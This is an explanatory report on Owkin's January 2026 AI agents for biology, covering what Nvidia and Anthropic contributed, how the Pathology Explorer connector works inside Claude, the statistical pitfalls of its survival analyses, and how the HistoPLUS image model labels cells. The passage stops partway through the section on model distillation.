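# Owkin's AI agents for biology and the roles of Nvidia and Anthropic

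## What did Owkin announce in January 2026?

Owkin is a French-American company that builds artificial intelligence for cancer research and drug development. On 12 January 2026, as the drug industry met in San Francisco for the J.P. Morgan Healthcare Conference, Owkin issued three press releases about AI agents for biology. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and runs tools over several steps to complete a task. The announcements involved two much larger companies, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Anthropic had added one of Owkin's agents to its assistant Claude, and Nvidia was working with Owkin on a language model that answers biology questions.

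The broadest release was what Owkin (2026) called an agentic infrastructure for biology. It lets drug companies and laboratories call Owkin's agents through a programming interface, from software they already use. Customers can also reach the agents through K Pro, Owkin's own product for drug research. Owkin presented the infrastructure as groundwork for "Biological Artificial Super Intelligence", its name for AI that can reason across all of biology.

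Claude was the first outside program to get one of these agents. In a separate release, Owkin (2026) announced that Pathology Explorer, its tool for measuring cells in tissue images, would be part of Anthropic's launch of new healthcare and life-science features. In the release on Nvidia, Owkin (2026) described a first collaboration in which it would use Nvidia's open models and training software to improve OwkinZero, its language model for biology.

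Owkin counted the Pathology Explorer release as the third in the series, yet in the infrastructure release it already called the Claude integration "just-announced". Anthropic had announced it first, on 11 January, in a launch also timed to the conference, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*. Anthropic gave the news much less weight than Owkin did, mentioning Owkin in one line, the last in a list of seven new life-science connections that also included the US clinical trials registry and the drug database ChEMBL. Anthropic also distinguished Claude for Healthcare, which serves clinics, insurers and patients, from Claude for Life Sciences, which is meant for researchers and includes Owkin's agent. Owkin combined the two names as "Claude for Healthcare and Life Sciences".

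### Language models, agents and connectors

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before answering. In much of this further training, the model attempts questions whose answers are already known, and reasoning that leads to a correct answer becomes more likely.

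*OwkinZero* (Bigaud, Cabeli and colleagues, 2025) argues that this method suits biology particularly well. Experiments supply many known answers, but people have rarely written down the correct reasoning behind them, and more than one line of reasoning may be valid. One of the paper's questions is whether a gene called VAC14-AS1 is more active in oesophageal tumours or in the healthy tissue around them. The model can be rewarded for choosing correctly without an expert having to write out the reasoning. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, places OwkinZero within a wider shift in biology from learning by example towards reinforcement learning, the technical name for training by reward.

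A language model on its own only produces text. In an agent, the model can also use tools. It takes a request, picks a tool such as a database search or a statistical test, and uses the result to choose the next step. Owkin defines agentic AI more loosely, as software that can plan, act and adapt on its own to reach a set goal, and it applies the word "agent" broadly.

Anthropic calls an outside service that a user attaches to Claude a connector. Owkin's connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets tools and assistants from different companies exchange information. cBioPortal's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide from a cancer-data project, describes MCP servers as bridges between an AI model and outside databases or services. Through such a server, Claude can retrieve a structured list of available cancer types and use it in its next request.

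### Tissue slides and cancer datasets

To examine a tumour, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue and colours it with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns the cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner can then record the slide as a very large image. These "H&E" slides are the most widely available data in oncology, according to Owkin's *AI Tools*. Pathologists have read them by eye for decades, and their readings vary somewhat. Software can instead measure features of a slide, such as the number of cells of each kind or how closely immune cells surround the tumour.

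Such a number becomes interesting if it is a biomarker, a measurable feature that predicts how a disease will develop or respond to treatment. A common first check is survival analysis, in which the researcher splits patients into those with high and low values of the feature and compares how long the two groups live. This requires slides that come with a record of what happened to the patients.

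The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection, combines tumour images, molecular data and patient outcomes. It is the collection that users of Pathology Explorer in Claude can explore. MOSAIC, short for Multi Omic Spatial Atlas in Cancer, is Owkin's own project with five hospitals and universities in Europe and the United States. Its distinctive feature is spatial transcriptomics, a technique that records which genes are active at each position in a piece of tissue. Conventional bulk measurement averages gene activity across the whole sample, so it can't show whether a gene is active in the tumour cells or in the supporting tissue next to them.

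MOSAIC covers more than 2,600 patients with ten kinds of cancer, according to Owkin's *Our most commonly asked questions*. K Pro customers can get part of the dataset as an add-on, while users of the free version get a sample of 60 patients, called MOSAIC Window. Owkin used TCGA and MOSAIC to write questions for OwkinZero.

### Three products under one headline

Nvidia and Anthropic were backing different things in the January news, and much of the confusion comes from treating it as the launch of a single "biology reasoning agent". SiliconANGLE's *Owkin unveils biology-focused AI agents for clinical research and drug discovery* (2026) covered the agents, the Anthropic integration and the Nvidia work in one story, so a quick reader could easily miss the distinction. Owkin contributed to the confusion when it described the Anthropic integration, in the Pathology Explorer release, as adding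 "deep biological reasoning" to Claude.

Owkin's *Pathology Explorer*, a page of its product documentation, describes software that turns H&E slides into data a researcher can query. The software uses an image model called HistoPLUS to find, outline and classify cells. Anthropic's *Owkin*, a page in its connector directory, lists HistoPLUS as the agent, while Owkin's documentation calls Pathology Explorer a "tool". "Tool" fits better because, in Claude, Claude interprets the researcher's request, chooses which measurement to fetch and explains the result. Owkin documents eleven functions for the connector, including listing the cancer types, retrieving cell measurements and running a survival analysis, and none of them passes a question to OwkinZero.

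OwkinZero is a family of reasoning models that work with text. Bigaud and colleagues turned all of the training data into multiple-choice questions, so the models received even MOSAIC's maps of gene activity as text. OwkinZero isn't used to find cells on a slide.

K Pro combines these components. It is built around a general-purpose language model, which customers can replace with another, according to Owkin's *K Pro’s architecture*. The model interprets the user's request and calls on data, tools and specialist models to answer it. Pathology Explorer is one of the tools, and Owkin's *Benchmarking Biology* (2026) describes OwkinZero as one of the specialist models that K Pro coordinates. Claude is an outside program from which people can call Pathology Explorer, and it is also one of the general-purpose models on which K Pro can run, as Owkin's *Our Vision* makes clear.

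| | Pathology Explorer | OwkinZero | K Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Image-analysis tool | Family of reasoning models | Product that coordinates models, tools and data |
| What goes in | Stained tissue slides | Biology questions in text | Research questions in ordinary language |
| What comes out | Cell measurements and statistics based on them | An answer with written reasoning | Analyses, charts and written answers |
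| Partner in the January news | Anthropic | Nvidia | None; it is Owkin's own route to the agents |

Confusingly, Owkin has also described K Pro in several ways. In the version of the infrastructure release published on Business Wire that day, Owkin (2026) referred to "Owkin K, an AI copilot". The copy on Owkin's website now has a newer company description, with K Pro as "an AI scientist".

### From hospital data to K Pro

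Thomas Clozel, an oncologist, and Gilles Wainrib, a professor of machine learning, founded Owkin in Paris in 2016. Clozel is its chief executive. Medical AI needs patient data, which hospitals can't freely share. Owkin's early solution was federated learning, in which a model trains inside each hospital and only what it has learned leaves, not the patient records.

Owkin's researchers also published a model in 2019 that used tissue slides to predict outcomes in mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. In 2020 they published another that estimated gene activity from the slide image alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Ecosystem* (2026), a case study, reports that Owkin announced in 2022 that two AI diagnostic tests from this work, RlapsRisk BC and MSIntuit CRC, had won approval for use in Europe. MSIntuit is a biomarker test that screens slides of colorectal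 tumours for signs of microsatellite instability, a genetic feature that helps doctors decide who may benefit from immunotherapy. Owkin has since spun off its diagnostics business as a separate company, Waiv.

Drug companies have been both customers and investors. Rosemain (2021), in *Drugmaker Sanofi invests $180 million in French AI startup Owkin*, reported for Reuters that the French drugmaker invested that sum in November 2021 for a stake that Clozel put at 10 to 15%. The deal valued Owkin at more than $1 billion. Sanofi also agreed to pay $90 million over three years for joint research on four cancers, plus payments tied to research milestones, according to Owkin (2021). By January 2026, Owkin reported total funding of $300 million, so Sanofi's investment was about 60% of the total.

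Owkin began moving towards agents on 6 May 2025, when it launched K Navigator, a chat assistant that academic researchers could use for free to search 26.5 million scientific articles and explore 19 biomedical databases. It also gave them access to data from the 60 patients in MOSAIC Window, although at first Owkin admitted only a small group and put everyone else on a waiting list. In the announcement, published by insideHPC as *Owkin Launches K Navigator, Agentic Co-pilot for Biomedical Research* (2025), Owkin promised an extended version for the drug industry later that year. Owkin (2025) launched that version, K Pro, on 16 October for drug companies, smaller biotechnology firms and investors. K Pro had OwkinZero built in, and customers could add their own datasets.

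Most of the components existed before January 2026. Bigaud and colleagues had described OwkinZero in August 2025, and *Towards comprehensive cellular characterisation of H&E slides* (Adjadj, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) had presented HistoPLUS the same month. The changes in January were that people could use one of Owkin's tools from inside another company's assistant and that Nvidia had joined the work on the reasoning model.

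### The claims Owkin made that day

Owkin's most widely repeated claim was that Pathology Explorer classifies cells with 23.7% better accuracy while using five times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The percentage comes from the HistoPLUS paper by Adjadj and colleagues. Owkin also said that the tool cuts computing time "from weeks to hours" compared with larger models. SiliconANGLE repeated all these figures and said the comparison was with other agents built for the same kind of research.

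Owkin's other main claim was that it had collected patient data from more than 800 hospitals over a decade. It said that the models behind Pathology Explorer were trained on tissue images from this network, whose size it also gave as 104 healthcare centres. In the infrastructure release, Owkin said that other companies, by contrast, rely mainly on data from laboratory research. Owkin's data are "multimodal", meaning that they combine different kinds of information about patients, such as tissue images and gene activity. Owkin said that the Claude integration was the first to give a broad professional audience access through MCP to a highly specialised biological agent trained mainly on such data.

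Owkin also counted eight of the ten largest drug companies among its partners. It expected its agents to speed up drug discovery and help more clinical trials succeed, but gave no figures for either.

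## What did Nvidia and Anthropic contribute?

Nvidia gave Owkin models, training software and technical help, while Anthropic made one of Owkin's tools available in Claude. Neither company appears to have invested in Owkin, so calling its agents "backed" by them is misleading.

### No sign of an investment

None of the three January releases mentions a stake, a payment or a funding round involving either company. The infrastructure release lists Anthropic among Owkin's partnerships, and the release on Nvidia describes a collaboration. The releases quote only Owkin's chief executive, Thomas Clozel.

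Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic is among Owkin's known investors. According to ActuIA, investors in an early round included the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the insurer MACSF and several venture funds, including GV, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Sanofi invested in 2021. In June 2022 the US drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb paid $80 million up front, partly in fees and partly as the lead investor in a new round. That deal took the total raised to $300 million, according to pharmaphorum's *Owkin bags $180m BMS alliance for cardiovascular clinical trials*. Owkin gave the same total in January 2026, so it had probably raised little or nothing in between.

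The one financing in 2026 funded Waiv, the diagnostics business that Owkin spun off, rather than Owkin itself. Owkin (2026) announced in March that Waiv had raised $33 million in a round led by OTB Ventures and Alpha Intelligence Capital.

The infrastructure release cited Owkin's partnerships as proof that industry leaders had validated its work. An investment by Nvidia or Anthropic would have been much better proof, so the release would probably have mentioned one. But Owkin is a private company, and a small holding could have gone unreported.

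### Nvidia's models and training software

Nvidia is best known for the chips that run much of the world's AI, but it also publishes models and software that make those chips more useful. Owkin named three of these in its release. Nemotron is a family of open language models that other companies can download and train further. NeMo is a collection of software for building and adapting models, and NeMo RL is the part of it that handles reinforcement learning.

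Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing because the model has to write many answers, learn from their scores and repeat the process. For a large model, Nvidia's NeMo RL library spreads this work over many processors and keeps the copies that write answers up to date with the copy that is learning. Owkin said that its new version of OwkinZero uses the library. The company has also used NeMo RL to train a model that proposes drug targets.

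SiliconANGLE added a fourth item, cuCIM, an Nvidia library for processing large images. Owkin's release doesn't mention it, and OwkinZero seems unlikely to need it because it works with text. cuCIM would make more sense for the tissue slides that Pathology Explorer measures.

Nemotron and NeMo RL are open, so Owkin could have used them without any agreement with Nvidia. The collaboration should therefore add something else, and the release mentions Nvidia's infrastructure and expertise. But Owkin didn't say how much computing power or staff time Nvidia would provide, or for how long. Owkin's researchers published their OwkinZero results five months before this first collaboration, so it probably didn't contribute to them.

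Owkin was a small part of Nvidia's own news that day. Nvidia (2026) led with an expansion of BioNeMo, its open platform for AI in biology and drug discovery. Despite the similar name, BioNeMo is mostly for working with molecules, while companies use NeMo to build language models and agents. One of the models Nvidia added to BioNeMo in January predicts the structure of RNA, and another helps ensure that chemists can make the drugs an AI system designs.

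Nvidia's biggest partner in the announcement was the drugmaker Eli Lilly. The two companies are setting up a joint laboratory and expect to invest up to $1 billion in staff, infrastructure and computing over five years. Nvidia also announced work with Thermo Fisher, a maker of laboratory equipment, on instruments that need less human supervision. Owkin appeared in one bullet point, among three companies that build "AI scientists" with Nvidia's open models and NeMo. Nvidia announced no joint laboratory or funding amount for Owkin.

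### A benchmark without scores

Owkin reported on the next stage of the work in June 2026, in a blog post timed to BIO, a large biotechnology convention in San Diego. Owkin had tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B model on questions about drugs and cancer cells. The model has about 30 billion parameters, which makes it fairly small by current standards. Owkin compared it with Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and with several leading commercial models that it didn't name.

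The questions came from PharmacoDB, a public database that combines the results of many laboratory experiments in which researchers expose cancer cell lines to drugs and measure how well the cells survive. A cell line is a population of cells that a laboratory can keep growing, usually descended from one patient's tumour. Because scientists know a good deal about each line's genes, they can look for genetic reasons why a drug works on some lines and fails on others.

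Owkin divided the questions into four groups by whether the model had already seen the drug and whether it had already seen the cell line. When it has seen both, a model can do well by relying on how similar pairs behaved. When only the cell line is new, it has to generalize from the drug's effects on other cells, and when only the drug is new, it has to generalize from other drugs' effects on the same cells. The hardest case is a new drug on a new cell line, which is also the most interesting for drug discovery because researchers in that field often work with untested compounds.

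This is a sensible design, but it is difficult to apply to models that other companies have trained. PharmacoDB is public, so a commercial model may have been trained on its contents. Owkin didn't explain how it ensured that an "unseen" drug was new to each model. It also didn't say whether it had trained any of the models on the "seen" examples or only included them in the prompt.

The bigger problem is that Owkin gave no scores. It didn't rank the models or say how many questions it had asked, and no results appear to have come out since. In the post, Owkin argues that drug companies need to know precisely where a model performs well and fails, but it doesn't provide this information for any model it tested. It said only that Nemotron had provided an "initial baseline", a starting point for comparison that doesn't show how good the model is. It also didn't say that it had rebuilt OwkinZero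 on Nemotron.

Owkin suggested that the study's results could also help Nvidia develop its models for the life sciences.

Owkin planned to adopt the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit next, which Nvidia announced at the same convention. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia bets on agentic AI to turbocharge biotech discovery*, described it as software that turns general language models into agents for biology and chemistry. Such an agent could search the literature, design a protein and then help run the laboratory work. The toolkit presumably appeals to Owkin because it could give K Pro more specialist tools to call on, but Owkin wrote only that it would "unlock" specialised biological intelligence and speed up its drug discovery, without naming a feature or a date.

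The toolkit won't set Owkin apart from its competitors. Kimberly Powell, who runs Nvidia's healthcare business, said at the convention that every life-science company was "about to become an agent builder". If Powell is right, some drug companies that might buy K Pro will instead build their own version with Nvidia's software. Within a week, Anthropic was using the toolkit in its own product.

### What Anthropic added to Claude in January

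Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, mainly for early research, such as analysing biological data and planning experiments. In January 2026 it extended the product to clinical trials and the documents companies send to regulators. It also introduced Claude for Healthcare, which let Claude look up what the US Medicare programme covers, find the codes hospitals use for diagnoses and check a doctor's registration. Some US subscribers could also connect their own medical records.

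Owkin belonged to the life-science half of the launch. Most of the other new connectors there give Claude something to look up:

- Medidata has records of how quickly past clinical trials enrolled patients and how well each trial site performed.
- ClinicalTrials.gov is the US register of trials.
- bioRxiv and medRxiv hold research papers that have usually not yet been through peer review.
- Open Targets helps researchers to find and rank molecules in the body that a drug might act on.
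- ChEMBL is a database of drugs and other biologically active compounds.
- ToolUniverse is a library of more than 600 scientific tools.

Owkin's connector was the only one of the seven new connectors that Anthropic described as analysing images. The seven joined six older life-science connectors, including those for the PubMed literature database and the laboratory software company Benchling. Anthropic made the new connectors available to all Claude subscribers, so people who had never bought anything from Owkin could use its tool.

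Anthropic developed MCP, the open standard that links the two systems, as Kahn explained, and Owkin wrote the software that makes its agents work with it. Anthropic also contributed Claude and an audience. Owkin mentions no fee in either direction and no promise of exclusivity in its release. Without exclusivity, Anthropic could add a rival pathology tool, and Owkin could offer its agents through other assistants.

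### Anthropic moves into drug research

In January, Anthropic was selling software to drug researchers, and by the end of the year it was also trying to discover drugs. In April it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up only a few months old, for about $400 million, more than Owkin had raised in its first ten years. *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (Muppidi and Palazzolo) reports that Coefficient was building a platform for AI to plan drug research and manage dealings with regulators.

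Anthropic then released Claude Science, an application for researchers, on 30 June. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coordinating agent with more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors, in fields such as genomics and protein structure. This agent can start other agents and give them parts of a task. A separate reviewer agent checks citations and calculations, and the program keeps the code behind every figure so that others can reproduce it. Claude Science uses Nvidia's BioNeMo Agent Toolkit to run specialist models, including Evo 2, which works with DNA sequences, and OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures.

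At the launch event, Anthropic said that it would also start its own drug programmes. They would cover early research, before human trials, on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. Anthropic's executives said that this choice would let them learn what the industry needs without competing directly with their pharmaceutical customers, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reported. Anthropic later said that the best way to find the bottlenecks was to "get deeply involved in real drug programs", as quoted in Udinmwen's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (2026).

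In July, Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a company with one employee that was developing treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026). By September, Anthropic had a biology laboratory to test ideas on real biological material as well as on a computer, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

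Large drug companies were also signing up. On 16 September, the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk announced that it would test Claude Science on selected research and development tasks and use Anthropic's models to write more of its software. Novo disclosed no financial terms (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*). In October, Anthropic published early results from six partners, including Bristol Myers Squibb.

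### Partner or competitor?

Anthropic distributes Owkin's specialised tool, Pathology Explorer, through Claude, a general assistant with many more users than Owkin's fairly small customer base. When Anthropic launched Claude Science, it said that its product benefits from partners' expertise and that more scientists reach the partners' tools through Claude. Users can add connectors to Claude Science, although Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Owkin. Anthropic is also a supplier to Owkin, since K Pro can run on Claude.

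Anthropic now competes with K Pro. Its product, Claude Science, is built much like K Pro, with a general language model that controls more specialised tools, and the two products do some of the same work. Manifold Bio, a company that designs medicines to reach particular tissues, used Claude Science to choose targets for its latest experiments, ranking the candidates by criteria learned from its own data. Owkin sells K Pro to drug companies for this sort of research.

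Owkin and Anthropic have customers in common, too. Bristol Myers Squibb led Owkin's 2022 funding round, and Sanofi, another Owkin investor, was among the companies Kahn listed as working with Anthropic in January. Neither drugmaker has to choose between the two, and large drugmakers often try several systems at once. But a company that already pays for Claude Science may ask what K Pro would add.

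*AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) argues that specialist AI companies have only a short time to show that they offer something the big laboratories can't build or buy. Owkin's best candidate is its patient data. Language models improve every few months, and anyone can download Nvidia's open software, but Owkin needed years of work with hospitals to assemble a collection like MOSAIC.

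In late November, The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from biotechnology and other industries to reach superhuman performance in those fields. Many companies are wary of trusting them with it. Owkin's connector avoids this problem, at least for now, because it lets researchers use Claude to explore the public TCGA collection but not MOSAIC.

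AI companies' interest in drug discovery could also help companies like Owkin. Davis (2026) wrote in *Big Tech's AI ambitions could be a boon for biotech startups* that this interest could bring independent biotechnology firms new buyers, investors and customers. Anthropic has already bought two such firms. It could one day invest in Owkin or pay for its data, but there is no public sign that Anthropic and Owkin have discussed either.

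## What can a researcher do with Owkin's agent inside Claude?

With Pathology Explorer connected to Claude, a researcher can ask about the cells in thousands of TCGA tumour slides without writing code. They can quickly explore an idea, such as whether patients with more of a certain immune cell live longer. But the connector doesn't work on the researcher's own slides, and its survival analysis is too simple to establish a biomarker.

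### One question, step by step

One sample question in Owkin's *Use Pathology Explorer in Claude* is whether plasma cell density is linked to overall survival in bladder cancer. Plasma cells, which Owkin calls "plasmocytes", are immune cells that make antibodies. Overall survival is the time until a patient dies of any cause.

Claude first has to translate the question into terms that Owkin's server accepts. Bladder cancer becomes TCGA_BLCA, the code for that patient cohort. Plasma cell density is harder to translate because Owkin's *Understanding Pathology Explorer's Analysis Capabilities* lists four versions of it: across the whole slide, in the tumour, in the tumour's core and in the supporting tissue inside that core. Claude can look up these options with other tools, but it has to choose one if the researcher doesn't specify.

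That choice can change the answer. *HistoAtlas* (Bannier, 2026) used HistoPLUS to measure cells in TCGA slides and compared the results with patients' survival. In breast cancer, patients with more lymphocytes (another kind of immune cell) inside the tumour tended to live longer, but lymphocytes in the supporting tissue had no clear link to survival.

Claude then calls the survival tool, sending the name of the measurement, the cohort, the outcome and a "stratify" setting, which presumably splits the patients into groups. The outcome can be overall survival or progression-free survival (the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies). The request travels to Owkin's server from Anthropic's cloud, not from the researcher's computer, according to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*. Owkin's server sends back survival curves, which Claude explains in words.

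None of the tools takes an image as input, so Owkin presumably measured the slides in advance. If so, the server only has to look up the plasma cell densities and run a standard statistical analysis.

### What the survival curves show

The survival tool draws Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of patients still alive as time passes. A curve starts at 100% and drops whenever someone dies. Researchers lose touch with some patients, and others are still alive when the study ends. The method counts these patients only until researchers stop following them.

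Suppose a group has ten patients. When one dies, the curve falls to 90%. If four others then leave the study, only five remain, so the next death cuts the curve by a fifth, to 72%. In general, the estimated share alive at time *t* is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

where dᵢ is the number of deaths at each time up to *t*, and nᵢ is the number of patients whom researchers were still following just before it.

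For a possible biomarker, the software draws one curve for patients with high values and another for those with low values, then checks for a gap between them. Bannier did this for 960 breast cancer patients, splitting them in half by how many lymphocytes they had inside the tumour.

Splitting patients this way is easy to understand, but it loses information because a patient just above the dividing line counts the same as one far above it. The position of the line can also affect the result, and Owkin doesn't document where its tool puts it. The only documented output is the curves. If the plot doesn't include a statistical test, Claude has to judge the gap between them by eye, which isn't good enough when the groups are small or the curves are close together.

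### The other tools

Survival analysis is one of eleven tools in the connector. The others are mostly for finding, checking and exporting the measurements:

- **Looking up what is available:** Four tools describe Pathology Explorer, list its cell types, list its cohorts and explain its measurements.
- **Filtering:** Two tools find the slides, or the small square tiles within a slide, with the highest or lowest values of a measurement. They return the top ten unless Claude asks for something else.
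- **Retrieving measurements:** One tool returns the numbers for particular slides.
- **Showing images:** One tool shows a small picture of a whole slide, and another shows a set of tiles with the model's predictions.
- **Exporting data:** One tool provides a link to download the measurements as a Parquet file, a table format that common statistics software can open.

The tile images are especially useful because a pathologist can check whether the cells the model labelled as plasma cells look like plasma cells. Owkin's current guide includes both tile tools, but Anthropic's directory entry, which lists nine tools, omits them.

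Owkin provides 61 measurements for each slide. They include cell counts and densities, the size and shape of cell nuclei, and the area of each tissue region. Some describe how cells are arranged, such as the average number of lymphocytes within 20 micrometres of each cancer cell and how widely lymphocytes are spread across the slide. Two tumours can have the same density of lymphocytes but very different arrangements, which a simple count would not show.

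Some questions need information that the slides don't contain. In one sample request that Anthropic published at launch, a researcher looks for lung cancer patients who might be resistant to immunotherapy. Claude can find tumours with few immune cells, which is a reasonable place to start. But TCGA has no data on how patients responded to immunotherapy, as Bannier points out, so Claude can't use it to check whether these patients were resistant.

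### Access and limits

The connector covers 26 TCGA cohorts and six cell types: cancer cells, four types of immune cell (lymphocytes, plasma cells, neutrophils and eosinophils), and fibroblasts, which help build supporting tissue.

The cohorts probably aren't equally reliable. Bannier, who also worked on HistoPLUS, excluded five of them (three kidney cancers, sarcoma and a lymphoma) from HistoAtlas because their main cell types were too different from those the model had learned to recognise. The lymphoma is especially difficult because its cancer cells are themselves lymphocytes. The model was trained on bladder cancer, among others, so the answer to the sample question should be more reliable.

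According to Owkin, users need a free Owkin account and a paid Claude plan. The paid plan may no longer be necessary, because Owkin's setup uses a custom connector, which the user adds by entering a web address, and Anthropic now lets people on its free plan add one. On a Team or Enterprise plan, an administrator has to add the connector first. Sessions last 15 minutes, after which the user has to disconnect and reconnect.

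Drug companies should also check the terms of use. Owkin's *What is K Pro?* forbids commercial use of K Pro Free and tells users to validate the results independently. These terms may also apply to the connector, since it accepts the same free account.

Researchers can't analyse their own slides through the connector. They can give Claude a picture of a slide, but Claude would interpret it without Owkin's cell measurements.

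K Pro offers more, but users can't upload slides directly to its chat either. The chat accepts PDFs, text and tables. To use their own slides, customers have to arrange for Owkin to connect their data to K Pro. Owkin can then run its cell-detection model on the slides and save the results as a table that K Pro can use. Researchers who can program can also run HistoPLUS themselves, because Owkin has published its code and trained weights.

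K Pro also has the 26 TCGA cohorts, and adds IBDColEpi, a public collection of slides for research on inflammatory bowel disease. According to Owkin's comparison of the two versions, K Pro users can zoom and move around a whole slide, which they can't do in Claude, and ask their own questions about the measurement tables. The K Pro documentation includes sample requests for statistical tests and for survival models that adjust for age and tumour stage. The survival tool in Claude has no documented setting for either. A researcher could still do this work by exporting the measurements, matching them to TCGA's public patient records and analysing them separately.

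### Is it an agent that reasons?

In the bladder cancer example, Claude plans the analysis and interprets the results, while Pathology Explorer only returns them. The agent is therefore Claude together with Owkin's tools.

Owkin has a case for calling Pathology Explorer an agent. It is a specialized system that other AI systems can call on to measure cells consistently across thousands of slides, which a general language model can't easily do. Owkin's press release also presented it as one member of a "community of agents" in K Pro.

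But this makes almost any specialised model with a programming interface an agent. Pathology Explorer also does not meet Owkin's own definition of agentic AI, because nothing in the documentation suggests that it plans an analysis or changes its approach after an unexpected result.

Owkin's claim that the integration adds "deep biological reasoning" to Claude is harder to defend, because Claude does the reasoning, using evidence that Owkin supplies. Owkin was more accurate in its January documentation, where it wrote that the tool lets language models "reason over" the tissue around a tumour.

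An error could come from either HistoPLUS or Claude, and the fix depends on which. HistoPLUS might mistake another cell for a plasma cell, which a better language model wouldn't fix. Or the measurements might be right, but Claude might choose the wrong density or read too much into a small gap between two curves. The answer could also change after an update to either system. Anthropic warns that it can't verify that a connector's tools will work as intended or stay the same. A researcher who finds something interesting should therefore save the exported data and note which measurement, cohort and outcome Claude used.

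### The risk of chance findings

The connector makes it easy to test many ideas, which also makes it easy to find links that aren't real. Researchers often call a result statistically significant if a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there was no real link. That threshold is reasonable for one planned test but works badly for a long search, because each additional test is another chance to find a false link.

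A researcher who tested only the whole-slide density of each cell type, across 26 cohorts, six densities and two survival outcomes, could run 26 × 6 × 2 = 312 tests. If none of the densities had a real link to survival, about 5% of the tests, or 16, would still pass the threshold by chance. On the same assumption, testing all 61 measurements would mean 3,172 tests and about 159 false findings.

A researcher can have this problem without running every test. They might ask about plasma cells in bladder cancer, find nothing, try neutrophils, switch to progression-free survival and stop when the curves separate. The final answer would look like the result of a single test. If the researcher then opened a new chat to discuss it, Claude might not have access to the earlier attempts.

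The simplest protection is to choose the measurement, outcome and dividing line before looking at any results. A researcher who runs many tests should correct for all of them, including the ones that found nothing. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 312 would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 312, or about 0.00016. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it can hide real links.

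The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to keep false findings to a small share, often 5%, of the results that pass. The researcher ranks the results from the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real link) to the largest. With 312 tests, the threshold is about 0.00016 for the first result, 0.0016 for the tenth and 0.05 for the last. The researcher finds the last result in this order that meets its own threshold, then accepts it and every result before it. Bannier used this method on 5,623 possible links between slide measurements and survival, correcting within smaller groups of related tests, and 260 passed.

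Correction deals only with chance, so a real link can still be misleading. If tumours caught early contain more plasma cells, for example, patients with many plasma cells would live longer because doctors had found their cancer sooner, even if the cells did nothing to help. A Cox regression, a standard statistical model of survival, can estimate the link while holding tumour stage and other factors constant.

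This adjustment can change a study's result. Bannier at first found that patients with more lymphocytes along the edge of their tumours lived longer in both breast and liver cancer. After adjustment for age, sex, stage and the hospital that supplied the tissue, neither link was statistically significant.

The last step is to repeat the test on different patients. Bannier hadn't yet done this and described all HistoAtlas findings as hypotheses that need independent confirmation. The connector can't provide that confirmation because all its cohorts come from TCGA. For the plasma cell question, a researcher would need slides and survival records from another group of bladder cancer patients, and could measure the slides with the public version of HistoPLUS.

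## How does the image model work, and what does the 23.7% claim mean?

HistoPLUS, the image model behind Pathology Explorer, is good at finding cell nuclei but much less reliable at identifying the type of cell. The 23.7% in Owkin's press releases is its relative gain over one other model, based on average scores of about 0.39 out of 1 for HistoPLUS and 0.31 for the other model. For the six cell types that researchers can study in Claude, the gain was only about 9%.

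### From an image to labelled cells

A scanned slide is too large to process in one piece, so HistoPLUS works on small square tiles. Adjadj and colleagues trained and tested it on tiles 112 micrometres wide, which contain roughly 100 nuclei each.

The first part of the model is H0-mini, an encoder that turns the image into numbers describing it. H0-mini is a vision transformer. It cuts the tile into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates each list using the others. The final numbers for a patch reflect both the patch and the tissue around it.

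The second part is a decoder, which turns those numbers into maps of the tile. Owkin took its design from CellViT, an earlier model for analysing cells. The decoder uses outputs from four depths of the encoder and has three branches, each with a different task.

One branch predicts whether each pixel belongs to a nucleus. On its own, this would merge touching nuclei into a single blob, a common problem because tumour cells are often tightly packed. A second branch therefore estimates each pixel's horizontal and vertical position relative to the centre of its nucleus. From left to right across a nucleus, the horizontal value rises steadily from negative to positive. If another nucleus begins at the right-hand edge, the value suddenly drops back to negative, and the software draws a boundary at the drop.

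The third branch predicts a cell type for every pixel. The model then labels each nucleus with the most common prediction among its pixels. If 70 pixels are classified as lymphocyte and 30 as plasma cell, the model labels the whole nucleus a lymphocyte.

### A small model that learned from a large one

H0-mini has 86 million parameters, which is small for an encoder of this kind. It gets much of its ability from a larger model, H-Optimus-0, through distillation.

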